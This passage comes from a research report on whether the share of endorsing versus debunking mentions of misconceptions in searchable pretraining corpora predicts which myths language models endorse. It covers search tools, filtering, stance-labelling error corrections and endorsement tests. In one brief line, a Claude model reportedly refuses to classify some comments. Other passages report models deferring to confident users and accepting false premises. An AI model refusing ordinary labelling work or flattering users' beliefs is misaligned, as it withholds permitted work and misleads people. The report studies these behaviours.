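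Searches are slower in infini-gram mini than in infini-gram because the program has to reconstruct the positions and text that its index leaves out. In tests, it took up to 0.4 seconds to count short phrases and 8 to 25 seconds to count very long ones, depending on the corpus. Sample queries in the two services' documentation give a rough comparison. infini-gram counted 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama in 0.7 milliseconds. infini-gram mini counted 3,202,538 in DCLM-baseline, a collection of web pages about three times as large, in 721 milliseconds. Either is fast enough to search for a few hundred misconceptions.

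The infini-gram mini API accepts only one string per query, so it cannot search for two separate words together. It is also case-sensitive, so a search for "bats are blind" would miss every sentence that opens with "Bats are blind".

### WIMBD

WIMBD, the toolkit introduced in *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), is better suited to word pairs. Its search half uses Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. For the five bat documents, the list for "bats" is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the list for "blind" is 1, 2, 3, 5. A query for both words returns the documents that appear on both lists. Elasticsearch can also retrieve the documents' text and handle more complicated combinations of AND and OR.

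WIMBD's other component scans the whole corpus, splitting the work among many processors, to answer questions that no single query can, such as how many documents are copies of each other. Elazar and colleagues applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Xu and colleagues estimate that an Elasticsearch index takes up about twice as much space as the text, which puts it between the other two indexes in size.

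### Models with searchable corpora

Researchers can relate mentions of a misconception to a model's answers only if they can search the model's training corpus. The table lists the main pairs of models and corpora, with rounded token counts.

| Models | Corpus | Tokens | Search tools | Match to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | The Pile | 383 billion | infini-gram, infini-gram mini | same corpus |
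| T5 | C4 | 198 billion | infini-gram | same corpus |
| First LLaMA | RedPajama | 1.4 trillion | infini-gram | public imitation of a private corpus |
| First OLMo models | Dolma | 2.6 trillion (version 1.7) | infini-gram | depends on the version |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 training data | 4.6 trillion | infini-gram, OLMoTrace | all training stages |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | 5.9 trillion | OLMoTrace | reconstruction of the training data |
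| Olmicro | Olmicro training data | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion, by model size | researchers must build an index | released by the developer |

The first LLaMA is the weakest match in the table. Meta did not release LLaMA's training corpus, and RedPajama is an attempt to reproduce it, so a count in RedPajama is only an estimate of the count in LLaMA's corpus. The RedPajama-INCITE models are an exact match because their developers trained them on RedPajama.

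Counts can also depend on the version of the corpus. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens and a small model, OLMo-1B, trained on it. infini-gram's public index now includes only a sample of that version, 1.6. Its *Changelog* announced in June 2024 that version 1.7 would replace it. A study that counted mentions in version 1.6 might get different numbers if repeated with the current service.

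The other public indexes appear to be working. In June 2026, infini-gram still listed the Pile, C4, RedPajama, Dolma 1.7 and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models, but not Dolma 3. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed infini-gram's web page as running in March 2026. In July 2026, infini-gram mini offered the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the monthly Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025. WIMBD's code is open, so researchers can use it to index a corpus themselves.

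The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists separate downloads for the stages of Olmo 3's training, from the pretraining mix to reinforcement learning. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus as other model families with public training data, code and weights. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. With these, researchers could see whether and when a model begins to endorse a misconception.

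These methods don't work for the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the training data private. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Google had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and linked this secrecy to competition. Outsiders can't count the mentions of a misconception in such a corpus or check a company's own count.

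Searching a public corpus instead of the model's own training data works reasonably well for trivia, as Kandpal and colleagues found, but it is riskier for estimating the support share. Two companies could start with the same web pages and filter out different amounts of endorsing and debunking text. The myths could then rank in the same order by total mentions in both companies' data but have different support shares.

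### Missed and irrelevant passages

An exact search finds only the wording in the query. A search for "vaccines cause autism" misses "the MMR shot made my son autistic", as well as a reply to a question about vaccines that says "yes, they give kids autism". It may also miss endorsements more often than debunkings, because fact-checkers tend to quote a claim in its standard form, while people who believe it put it in their own words. If so, the search would underestimate the share of mentions that endorse the claim.

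*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem with computer code.

Researchers renamed the variables in code and tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the source. It did better than a rival method on 7-token passages. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on how high it ranked the true source, because every new name broke the match.

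Shorter queries are therefore more likely to match reworded versions of a misconception, and a word pair is about the shortest useful query. Other tools allow inexact matches. For example, *SoftMatcha* (2025) describes a search engine that does this in corpora of billions of words, rather than trillions.

Short queries match more irrelevant text. A clinic's web page might list vaccines and autism assessments among its services without connecting them. Kandpal and colleagues had the same problem with trivia questions. Allowing more distance between "vaccine" and "autism" finds more real mentions of the misconception, but also more clinic pages.

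Researchers can estimate how many of a query's matches are irrelevant by reading a random sample of them. To estimate how many mentions the query missed, they have to run a broader query, perhaps on part of the corpus, and read the additional matches.

An English query also misses mentions in other languages, such as "las vacunas causan autismo". This matters little for Olmo 3, whose developers kept only web pages that a classifier identified as English, but a multilingual model's training data may contain the same myth in dozens of languages.

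A corpus also cannot contain a myth that arose after its developers collected the text. C4 dates from 2019, so *Diagnosing our datasets* has no figures from it for two claims about COVID. A zero count for such a myth differs from one for an old myth that nobody repeats, because the model had no chance to learn either the claim or its refutation.

The cutoff can differ between sources within one corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on those models, gives a cutoff of December 2024 for web pages but March 2023 for Wikipedia. If a rumour spread in early 2024, the corpus could contain posts repeating it but not the Wikipedia article correcting it. Searching a newer index can return text that the model was not trained on. Most of the text in a 2025 crawl was already online in 2024, but Olmo 3 was not trained on the rest. For a rumour from 2026, even the crawls in infini-gram mini are too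 old, although Common Crawl has released newer ones, including 2.10 billion pages from June 2026.

### Copies, filters and repeated text

Popular text appears on the web many times. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in the Pile were exact copies of other documents. These copies should count only if the model's developers left them in the training data, since each one was then another training example.

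Removing duplicate texts can greatly change the support share. Suppose 200 people each write their own post endorsing a myth, and 20 fact-checks each appear on 40 news sites. The web then has 200 endorsing mentions and 800 debunking ones, so the support share is 0.2. Keeping one copy of each text leaves 200 endorsing mentions and 20 debunking ones, which raises the share to 0.91.

Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, language and similar features left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies reduced these to 9.7 billion. Only 3.15 billion, about one in 80 of the original documents, reached the final pretraining mix, so a count in the raw crawl is a poor guide to what the model was trained on.

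The developers sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then repeated the best pages up to seven times in training. In an example from the report, they discard the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and use the top 5% seven times. The quality classifier learned from examples that included chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so it might favour articles that explain why a claim is false over angry posts. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

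If it does, the effect could be large. For example, the pool might contain 100 endorsing posts and 10 debunking articles before this step. If 60 of the posts are discarded, the other 40 appear once, and each article appears seven times, the training data would contain 40 endorsing and 70 debunking mentions. The support share would fall from 0.91 in the pool to 0.36 in training.

Even the released training data does not show how often a model was trained on a given document. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 is a reconstruction that includes every document that contributed at least one token to training. The smaller model was trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens, while the developers stopped training the larger one at 5.5 trillion.

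After pretraining, many developers add a shorter stage, called mid-training, on text they consider especially good. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces OLMo 2's mid-training recipes, in which some sources appear several times. But the index that Liu and colleagues built for OLMoTrace leaves out mid-training sources that had already appeared in pretraining. A search of the index may therefore count a passage only once even if the model was trained on it in both stages.

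Developers can also reword source text before using it in mid-training. Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the mid-training text. If a discussion mentioned a myth, a search of the mid-training text for the original sentence might not find it.

The Pile includes deliberate repeats of some sources, so the number of copies of a text in its index partly reflects how often a model trained on the Pile saw that text.

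## Telling endorsing mentions from debunking ones

Searching for a misconception finds passages that mention it but does not show whether they endorse or debunk it. A search for a well-known claim can return hundreds of thousands of documents, too many to read, so researchers label a sample and estimate the overall proportions from it.

### Estimating the support share from a sample

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal did this for twelve disputed medical claims. They represented each claim by two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and counted the documents that contained both (N<sub>total</sub>). To exclude pages that contain the two words for unrelated reasons, they looked for documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, which is about 35 words, and kept at most 100 of them. The share of scanned documents that met this condition is

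ρ<sub>close</sub> = N<sub>close</sub> / N<sub>scanned</sub>.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each of these documents as supporting the claim, against it, or unknown. If *s*, *a* and *u* are the numbers of documents with each label, the support share is

R<sub>support</sub> = *s* / (*s* + *a*),

and the estimated number of endorsing documents in the corpus is

N<sub>support</sub> = *s* / (*s* + *a* + *u*) × ρ<sub>close</sub> × N<sub>total</sub>.

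Suppose that 200,000 documents contain both keywords, and that the keywords are close together in a quarter of those scanned. Of 100 labelled documents, 20 support the claim, 60 oppose it and 20 are unknown. The support share excludes the unknowns, so it is 20/80, or 25%. The estimated number of endorsing documents is 200,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 10,000, where 0.25 is the share with the keywords close together and 0.2 is the share of all labelled documents that support the claim.

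The share would be 40% if all 20 unknown documents endorsed the claim, and 20% if they all debunked it. Jia and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of their documents were unknown. Most of these were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and many were near-copies of each other. Leaving out such pages is reasonable because they take no side.

Other researchers use slightly different measures. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the sum of the two. This puts the support share on a scale from −1 to 1, so a share of 25% becomes −0.5. Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *MythTriage*, labelled YouTube videos for eight myths about opioid addiction and included neutral and irrelevant videos in the denominator.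 The example above scores −0.4 on their measure, but adding 900 irrelevant pages would change the score to −0.04, which makes the measure a poor choice for keyword searches.

### Sampling error

With 80 documents that take a side, the 95% confidence interval for the 25% share runs from about 17% to 36%. The interval for the number of endorsing documents runs from about 6,700 to 14,400, even if the one-quarter figure for close keywords is exact. Narrowing the margin on the share to 5 percentage points either way would take about 290 documents with a clear stance, or about 360 labelled documents if the stance of a fifth is unknown.

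These margins matter when researchers rank misconceptions by support share. If two myths have true shares of 25% and 35%, samples of 80 will put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. In a ranking of a dozen myths, many with shares closer together than that, some are likely to be out of order.

The intervals also assume that the documents are a random sample of the matches. A search engine may return the best matches first, or return them in the order it stored them, so the first 100 could come from a handful of sites. Ceron and colleagues avoided this with reservoir sampling, which goes through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of selection. It keeps the first *N* documents, then adds each later document, the *k*th, with probability *N*/*k*. Each document it adds replaces a random one already in the sample.

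They sampled whole corpora, which works for politics but not for a single myth. If a corpus of 3 billion documents contains 10,000 that endorse a myth, a random sample of 500,000 will include one or two of them. For misconceptions, it makes more sense to search for the myth first and then sample the matches at random.

The search used to collect mentions of a false claim can change the share that endorse it, and a larger sample does not correct this bias. Hou, van der Putten and Verberne (2022), in *The COVMIS-Stance Dataset*, collected 2,631 tweets about 111 false claims concerning COVID-19. Of the tweets found by searching for the title of a false news story, 83% favoured the claim, compared with 57% of those found by keyword. When the search was for links to the stories or to fact-checks of them, 59% of the tweets were against the claim.

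### What labelling errors do

Suppose 1,000 documents take a side on a myth and 40 of them (4%) endorse it. A model that labels 90% of the documents on each side correctly recognizes 36 of the endorsements but also mistakes 96 of the 960 refutations for endorsements. The measured share of endorsements is then 132 in 1,000, or about 13%, and nearly three-quarters of those 132 documents are actually refutations.

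At this accuracy, the measured share is 10% plus 0.8 times the true share. A true share of 25% is measured as 30%, 50% stays at 50%, and 96% is measured as about 87%. If the error rates are the same for every myth, they don't change the order of the myths, so they have little effect on a Spearman correlation between support share and endorsement.

But error rates probably vary between myths. Suppose 10% of the mentions of one myth endorse it, and its refutations are blunt, so the model labels 95% of them correctly. Only 5% of the mentions of another myth endorse it, but its refutations quote it at length, and the model labels only 80% of them correctly. If the model recognizes 90% of the endorsements of each myth, it will measure endorsement shares of about 14% for the first and 24% for the second, reversing their true order.

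Even equal error rates can distort the number of endorsing mentions. After the bigger bracelet scare, the invented walnut and bracelet myths each had 900 endorsing mentions, but the walnut myth had 100 debunking mentions and the bracelet myth had 8,100. With 90% accuracy, the model would find 820 endorsements of the walnut myth and 1,620 of the bracelet myth. The extra 800 are misread refutations. Labelling errors therefore distort the raw count more than the support share, which somewhat biases a study that compares the two as predictors of endorsement against the count.

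### Correcting the estimate

Researchers can undo the average effect of these errors if they know how often the model makes them. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the share of endorsing documents that the model labels correctly (its sensitivity) and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of debunking documents that it labels correctly (its specificity). If the true support share is θ, the measured share *p* is

*p* = *q*<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ),

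and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1).

In the example, this is (0.132 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Studies that use language models as judges are now starting to use it, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in models. The formula corrects the overall share but cannot identify which documents the model mislabelled.

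To estimate *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub>, people have to label some of the same documents by hand. The size of this calibration sample limits how precise the corrected share can be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance. When the model has labelled a very large number of documents, it reduces to

Var(θ) = [(1 − θ)² *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ² *q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)²,

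where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of debunking and endorsing documents in the calibration sample. With 100 of each, the corrected 4% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the true share could be anything from zero to 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the debunking side, since a small change in *q*<sub>0</sub> affects so many documents. Using 174 debunking and 26 endorsing documents instead reduces the margin to about 5 points.

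If people are going to read 200 documents anyway, they could choose 200 matches at random and calculate the share from those. For a true share of 4%, the margin of error would be under 3 points, smaller than the model's margin after correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when each method is preferable. If the model is 90% accurate for both kinds of mention, it gives the more precise estimate only for true shares between about 17% and 83%. Reading by hand is therefore practical and often better for a dozen myths, but a study of several hundred would need the model.

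In that case, researchers may want to reuse one calibration sample for many myths. The correction still works if the mix of endorsing and debunking documents varies between myths, but not if the error rates do. Choosing endorsing documents to label from those the model has already labelled as supportive would leave out the endorsements it missed and make *q*<sub>1</sub> look too high.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs that someone was vulnerable in 2,977 British police incident logs. The correction, based on a sample that people had reviewed, lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, but the intervals for the rarer types remained wide.

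*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a calibration sample measures how often the model agrees with the annotator, who may also be wrong. The annotator's mistakes therefore carry over into the result. The paper offers a further correction, but it requires the annotator's error rates and assumes that people and models make mistakes independently. That assumption may not hold, since both might well take a deadpan joke as sincere.

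The two-way formula also leaves out the unknown label. Suppose a myth has 100 endorsing and 100 debunking documents, and the model never confuses the two but labels 50 of the endorsing documents and 10 of the debunking ones as unknown. The measured support share is then 50/140, or 36%, instead of 50%. So labelling errors can lower the share as well as raise it. To correct for this, researchers need to know how often the model gives each of the three labels to each kind of document.

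In a separate part of their study, on medical abbreviations, Jia and colleagues had people check 50 of GPT-4o's judgements and found 98% agreement. They report no such check for the stance labels, so correcting their support shares for labelling errors would require labelling some of the documents again.

### Ambiguous mentions

Some passages are hard for people to label too. The table gives invented examples for the bracelet myth.

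| Passage | Stance of the sentence alone | Stance with the rest of the page |
|---|---|---|
| "Copper bracelets drain phone batteries," one user wrote. | unclear | debunking, if the article goes on to refute the user |
| Do copper bracelets drain phone batteries? | unclear | depends on the answer |
| My bracelet ate my phone battery and now it wants the toaster. | endorsing, if taken literally | a joke |
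| Some people say that their bracelets drain their phones. | unclear | endorsing, if the page advises taking bracelets off |
| Copper bracelets have no effect on phone batteries. | debunking | debunking |

Language models are known to misread quoted myths. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on false statements, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, and on replies refuting them. GPT-4 wrongly classified 10% of the refutations as misinformation, the same error rate as in the worked example. The rate was 25% for refutations containing quotation marks. GPT-4 made fewer errors when the reply used strong words such as "fake" or "lies" and more when the disagreement was subtle, which suggests it would misread a restrained medical article more often than an angry rebuttal.

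GPT-4's error rate fell from 10% to about 4% when the prompt included an explanation of the difference between asserting a claim and mentioning it, along with an instruction to reason step by step. The share of real misinformation it caught fell only slightly, from 92% to 90%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but these additions to the prompt are easy to make and worth using with newer models.

A headline phrased as a question neither endorses nor debunks a claim by itself. Hou and colleagues told their annotators to label tweets that questioned whether a claim was true as "neither". On a web page, the article below the headline usually shows whether the page endorses the claim. Index pages that list only headlines have no article text to check, so the unknown label suits them best.

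Personal stories can support a myth without stating it. A parent may write that a child had a vaccine and stopped speaking a week later, and leave the reader to connect the two. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which covers cancer misinformation on Reddit, separates personal experiences from unsupported claims. That separation may be too strict for predicting what a model learns, since the parent's story still links the vaccine to the symptom.

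Jia and colleagues found anecdotes like these when they tried their method on a true claim, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective against measles. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side opposed the claim. They attribute this to the anecdotes, but some of it could be labelling error. If GPT-4o labelled 90% of the documents on each side correctly, the true figure would be about 9%.

Jokes and fiction are hard to label as endorsing or debunking. A sarcastic comment that "my phone reception has been great since the vaccine" rejects the microchip myth without explicitly denying it, and a character in a novel may believe something the author does not. Either could still teach a model to associate the words. Researchers could label jokes and fiction separately and report the share of supporting mentions with and without them.

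"Some say" reporting is hard to classify because the sentence can be true even if the claim is false. For example, some parents do believe that vaccines caused their child's autism. If the page doesn't say whether they are right, the passage is unclear by this report's definition, but a reader might take it as mild support. Annotators need a rule for these cases before they start, or they will each make up their own.

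Many websites that list misconceptions state each myth first, under a heading such as "Ten myths about vaccines", and then correct it. If a labeller sees an entry without the heading, it may look like an endorsement. Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions words each entry as a correction, so the myth that bats are blind might appear only as a statement that bats can see. A search for "bats" and "blind" could miss this entry, and a labeller who does not know the myth may see only a fact about bats. Missing these entries makes the support share too high.

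Other pages contain both sides. A news story may quote a doctor and an anti-vaccine campaigner, or a debunking article may have comments that defend the myth. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the stance of text that language models write, uses a five-point scale with separate labels for texts that overwhelmingly take one side but briefly mention the other. With such a scale, a page mostly against a myth could count as, for example, three-quarters of a debunking mention and a quarter of an endorsing one, although any such weights are arbitrary.

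Jung and colleagues had 256 videos that supported some opioid myths and opposed others. To give each video one overall label, they classified 126 by hand and used GPT-4.1 for the other 130. For a study of individual misconceptions, a separate label for each myth is better.

### Labelling documents or sentences

Labelling sentences instead of whole documents can change the support share a great deal. Suppose 30 forum posts each endorse a myth once, and 10 fact-checks each mention it five times while refuting it. The support share is then 75% of documents (30/40) but 38% of mentions (30/80).

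Labeling whole documents keeps the context needed to interpret quotations and questions. This suits short pages on one subject, but a long page with an article, a comment section and links to other stories gets only one label. A passing remark also counts as much as a whole article about the myth.

Labelling each sentence separately counts every repetition of a misconception, which is closer to how training works. But if a fact-check opens with "The following claim is false", a labeller who sees only the claim lacks context that the model had in training.

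Labelling each mention in the context of its paragraph and any page title seems a sensible compromise. It handles most quotations and lets one page contribute to both the endorsing and debunking counts. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between keywords in characters but labelled whole documents, so their support shares are shares of documents.

### How accurate stance detection is

Studies usually report accuracy as a macro F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of texts given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of texts that should have the label that actually get it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average F1 across labels, with 1 being a perfect score.

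Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging recent result in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*. They collected 900 Reddit comments on three false or mostly false claims and labelled each as believing the claim, correcting it, or neither. The best model without special training, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a macro F1 of 0.50 in predicting these labels. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.62 after they trained it on labelled comments.

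Belief was the hardest label to detect, because people who accept a claim often express belief implicitly or sarcastically, while people who correct it tend to contradict it openly or cite evidence. RoBERTa's F1 for belief was 0.52, and no untrained model with balanced results exceeded 0.34. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 with generic labels and refused to classify some comments. If models miss endorsements in web pages in the same way, a support share based on their labels will be too low, unless they also mislabel enough refutations as support to offset the missed endorsements.

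The wording of the labels also affected scores. Labels written for a claim about who owns California's water raised one model's score on that claim from 0.31 to 0.54, but the gain was not consistent across topics.

Models do better on longer texts. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.89 for a version of RoBERTa that classified whole documents as pro, con or neutral on topics it had not seen in training. Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4o each video's title, description and transcript, along with five worked examples, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.87 depending on the myth.

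Ceron and colleagues ran the test closest to labelling pretraining text. They had two people label the stance of each of 200 documents from Dolma on political issues such as migration and welfare. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B both reached a macro F1 of 0.81. Average recall was 88% and average precision 77%, so nearly a quarter of the models' stance labels were wrong.

| Study | Texts | Model | Macro F1 |
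|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Tian and colleagues | Reddit comments on three claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Lee, Tian and colleagues | the same comments | RoBERTa, trained for the task | 0.62 |
| Ceron and colleagues | Dolma documents on political issues | GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.81 |
| Jung and colleagues | YouTube videos on eight myths | GPT-4o | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| *Factual Yet One-Sided* | documents on unseen topics | RoBERTa, trained for the task | 0.89 |

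The scores are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in subject, labels and length. All of these models are also weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, which may do better. But some of the test sets may be too easy. Jung et al. and Lee, Tian et al. both used a version of GPT-4o to help choose the texts that people then labelled, so endorsements too subtle for the model to detect would be less likely to get into the test.

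People also disagree about stance. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged 0.66 for the political documents, ranging from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on the environment, and was 0.67 for the tweets about COVID-19. A model cannot do much better than this when the annotators themselves disagree, so any support share depends partly on their rules.

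Labelling more than 100 documents per claim need not be expensive. Jung and colleagues used a small model for easy cases and sent the 5.4% that were hardest for it to GPT-4o. They estimated that 1.3 million labels cost about $1,300 this way, compared with $21,800 for GPT-4o alone and $59,500 for experts. The combined system's macro F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across myths about the same subject, and was lowest for the myth that physical dependence is the same as addiction.

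## Measuring whether a model endorses a misconception

To find out whether the support share in training text predicts which misconceptions a model endorses, researchers also need to score how readily the model endorses each one. Different tests can give the same model very different scores, because a model may deny that bats are blind when a user asks whether they are, but accept the myth when asked how blind bats hunt. The table shows five ways to test whether a model endorses this myth.

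| Method | Example | Sign of endorsement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Are bats blind? | "Yes" | the question itself suggests that the claim is in doubt |
| True/false or rating item | "Bats are blind." True or false? | "True", or a high rating | a habit of agreeing or disagreeing looks like a belief |
| Presupposing question | How do bats hunt if they are blind? | an answer that accepts the premise | the model may know better and not mention it |
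| Free text | Describe how bats perceive the world. | a passage that states or implies the myth | the myth may never come up, and someone has to label the text |
| Log-probability difference | "Bats are" followed by "blind" or by "able to see" | a higher probability for "blind" | the result depends on how the researcher words both endings |

### Direct questions and true/false items

Direct questions resemble what a doubtful user would type. For *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about 122 misconceptions in March 2023, using the form "I've heard of this claim: … Is it true?" One misconception was that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. The two chatbots supported 21.3% of the misconceptions on average. Some answers were neither a yes nor a no, so the researchers also labeled answers as partial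 support, noncommittal or unrelated.

When the questions were repeated or paraphrased, the error rate rose to 32.6%. With paraphrases, the chatbots took at least two stances on 44.7% of the misconceptions. Both chatbots are obsolete, but one answer per misconception is still too few to measure whether a model endorses it.

True/false items are easier to score. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 popular myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. A neutral prompt contained only the myth and an instruction to answer "True" or "False" before explaining. With this prompt, the models endorsed far fewer myths than people had in an earlier study.

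| Respondent | Myths believed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% |
| Llama 4 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| People, two samples | 51% and 63% |

The correct answer to every item was "False", so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Mixing in true statements would show whether a model can tell them from false ones. A few items are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm. A model that agrees with that claim has not clearly made a mistake.

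The models generally endorsed the fewest myths when Koopman and Zuccon put "I'm very sceptical of" before the myth, and the most when they put "I truly believe". This looks like deference to the user, but answers to the sceptical prompt are ambiguous. When the prompt asks whether the statement is true or false, "True" could mean that the myth is true or that the scepticism is justified.

Adding a short, model-written passage that argued for the myth had a larger effect. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 stayed at 4%. With passages arguing against the myths, GPT-4o accepted 8% and the other three models accepted none. Because a model can accept 8% of myths under one prompt and 51% under another, it has no single endorsement rate for a corpus count to predict, so researchers have to choose a prompt before they look at the counts.

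Tone also affects how models answer direct questions. In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues asked 17 models about false or controversial claims, using openings that ranged from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". A confident tone significantly affected 10 of the models and lowered their accuracy in debunking claims by up to 15%. In a separate test with questions drawn partly from satire and misleading forum posts, telling models to be brief reduced their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. Allowing only "True" or "False" as an answer forces extreme brevity and leaves no room for a correction, so it may also raise endorsement.

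Rating scales can record degrees of belief, but they make it easy to compare people and models unfairly. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, and conclude that models perpetuate autism myths more than people do.

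The study is weak evidence that models are more gullible than people, because the two figures measure different things. People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. For models, they recorded a percentage of agreement. A person who mildly doubts a myth and rates it 2 adds nothing to the human error rate, while a model that expresses the same doubt as 30% agreement adds 30 points for that item. The human figure is also hard to reconcile with the published results for each item, in which people agreed with the myths about 22% of the time on average and failed to agree with the facts about 28% of the time.

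### Questions that take a misconception for granted

A presupposing question takes a claim for granted, so the model has to correct the claim without being asked whether it is true. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 such questions in German. Each presupposed that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. One example was whether the audience had applauded after the politician's speech. They put every question to each of three models three times, and human annotators sorted the answers.

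| Model | Rejected the premise | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 2% | 92% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but two of its tables support the lower figure.) Plausibility made a large difference. GPT-4o rejected 94% of premises about unlikely activities, such as a magic show, but only 74% of premises about ordinary ones, such as a speech. Popular misconceptions tend to sound plausible, so models may reject them less often than these averages suggest.

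However, the conference appearances were invented, so the training text presumably contained no endorsing mentions of them, yet Mistral accepted 92% of the premises. A model can therefore score badly on presupposing questions because it generally accepts what users say, whatever its corpus contains. A study that relates answers to presupposing questions to corpus counts needs invented falsehoods as a control, to measure how often the model accepts claims it has not seen before. Jia and colleagues used both direct and presupposing questions for their twelve medical claims.

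A model may also accept a premise despite having learned that it is false. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested this on Minerva-7B, an assistant trained from scratch on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and presented a false version of each to the model in five ways. Minerva accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question presupposed them. It accepted only one to four when the prompt asserted the falsehood, for example by citing a made-up source or a supposed consensus, and then asked for the truth.

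The comparison changes both how the error is stated and what the question asks. In the example of a presupposing question, the user asks how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, while the other versions ask for the disputed fact. Minerva may have done better on those because the question drew attention to the error, rather than because an assertion is less persuasive than a presupposition.

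Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens to look for the true answer inside the model. This technique converts activity in a model's intermediate layers into scores for the words the model could produce. They counted the truth as readable if, at any layer between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, its token was among the ten highest-scoring of the 51,200 in Minerva's vocabulary. Minerva gave 29 wrong answers in the 125 tests. The truth was readable in 25 of those 29 cases, but it had the top score in only five.

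Finding "Paris" with the lens does not prove that Minerva was representing the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The prompt mentioned France, and a model could represent "Paris" simply because the two words often appear together. The study gives no false-positive rate for the lens. In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, the researchers removed the component of the model's activity that corresponded to the false word, such as "London", and had the model answer again. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random component corrected none. In those 11 cases, the model could produce the right answer once the false word stopped interfering.

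A model's failure to correct a false premise does not show that it has learned the falsehood. Minerva's errors also don't show what post-training does, because the researchers did not test the base model. Almost nobody believes that London is the capital of France, so the results may not apply to claims that are endorsed thousands of times in pretraining text.

### Free-text answers

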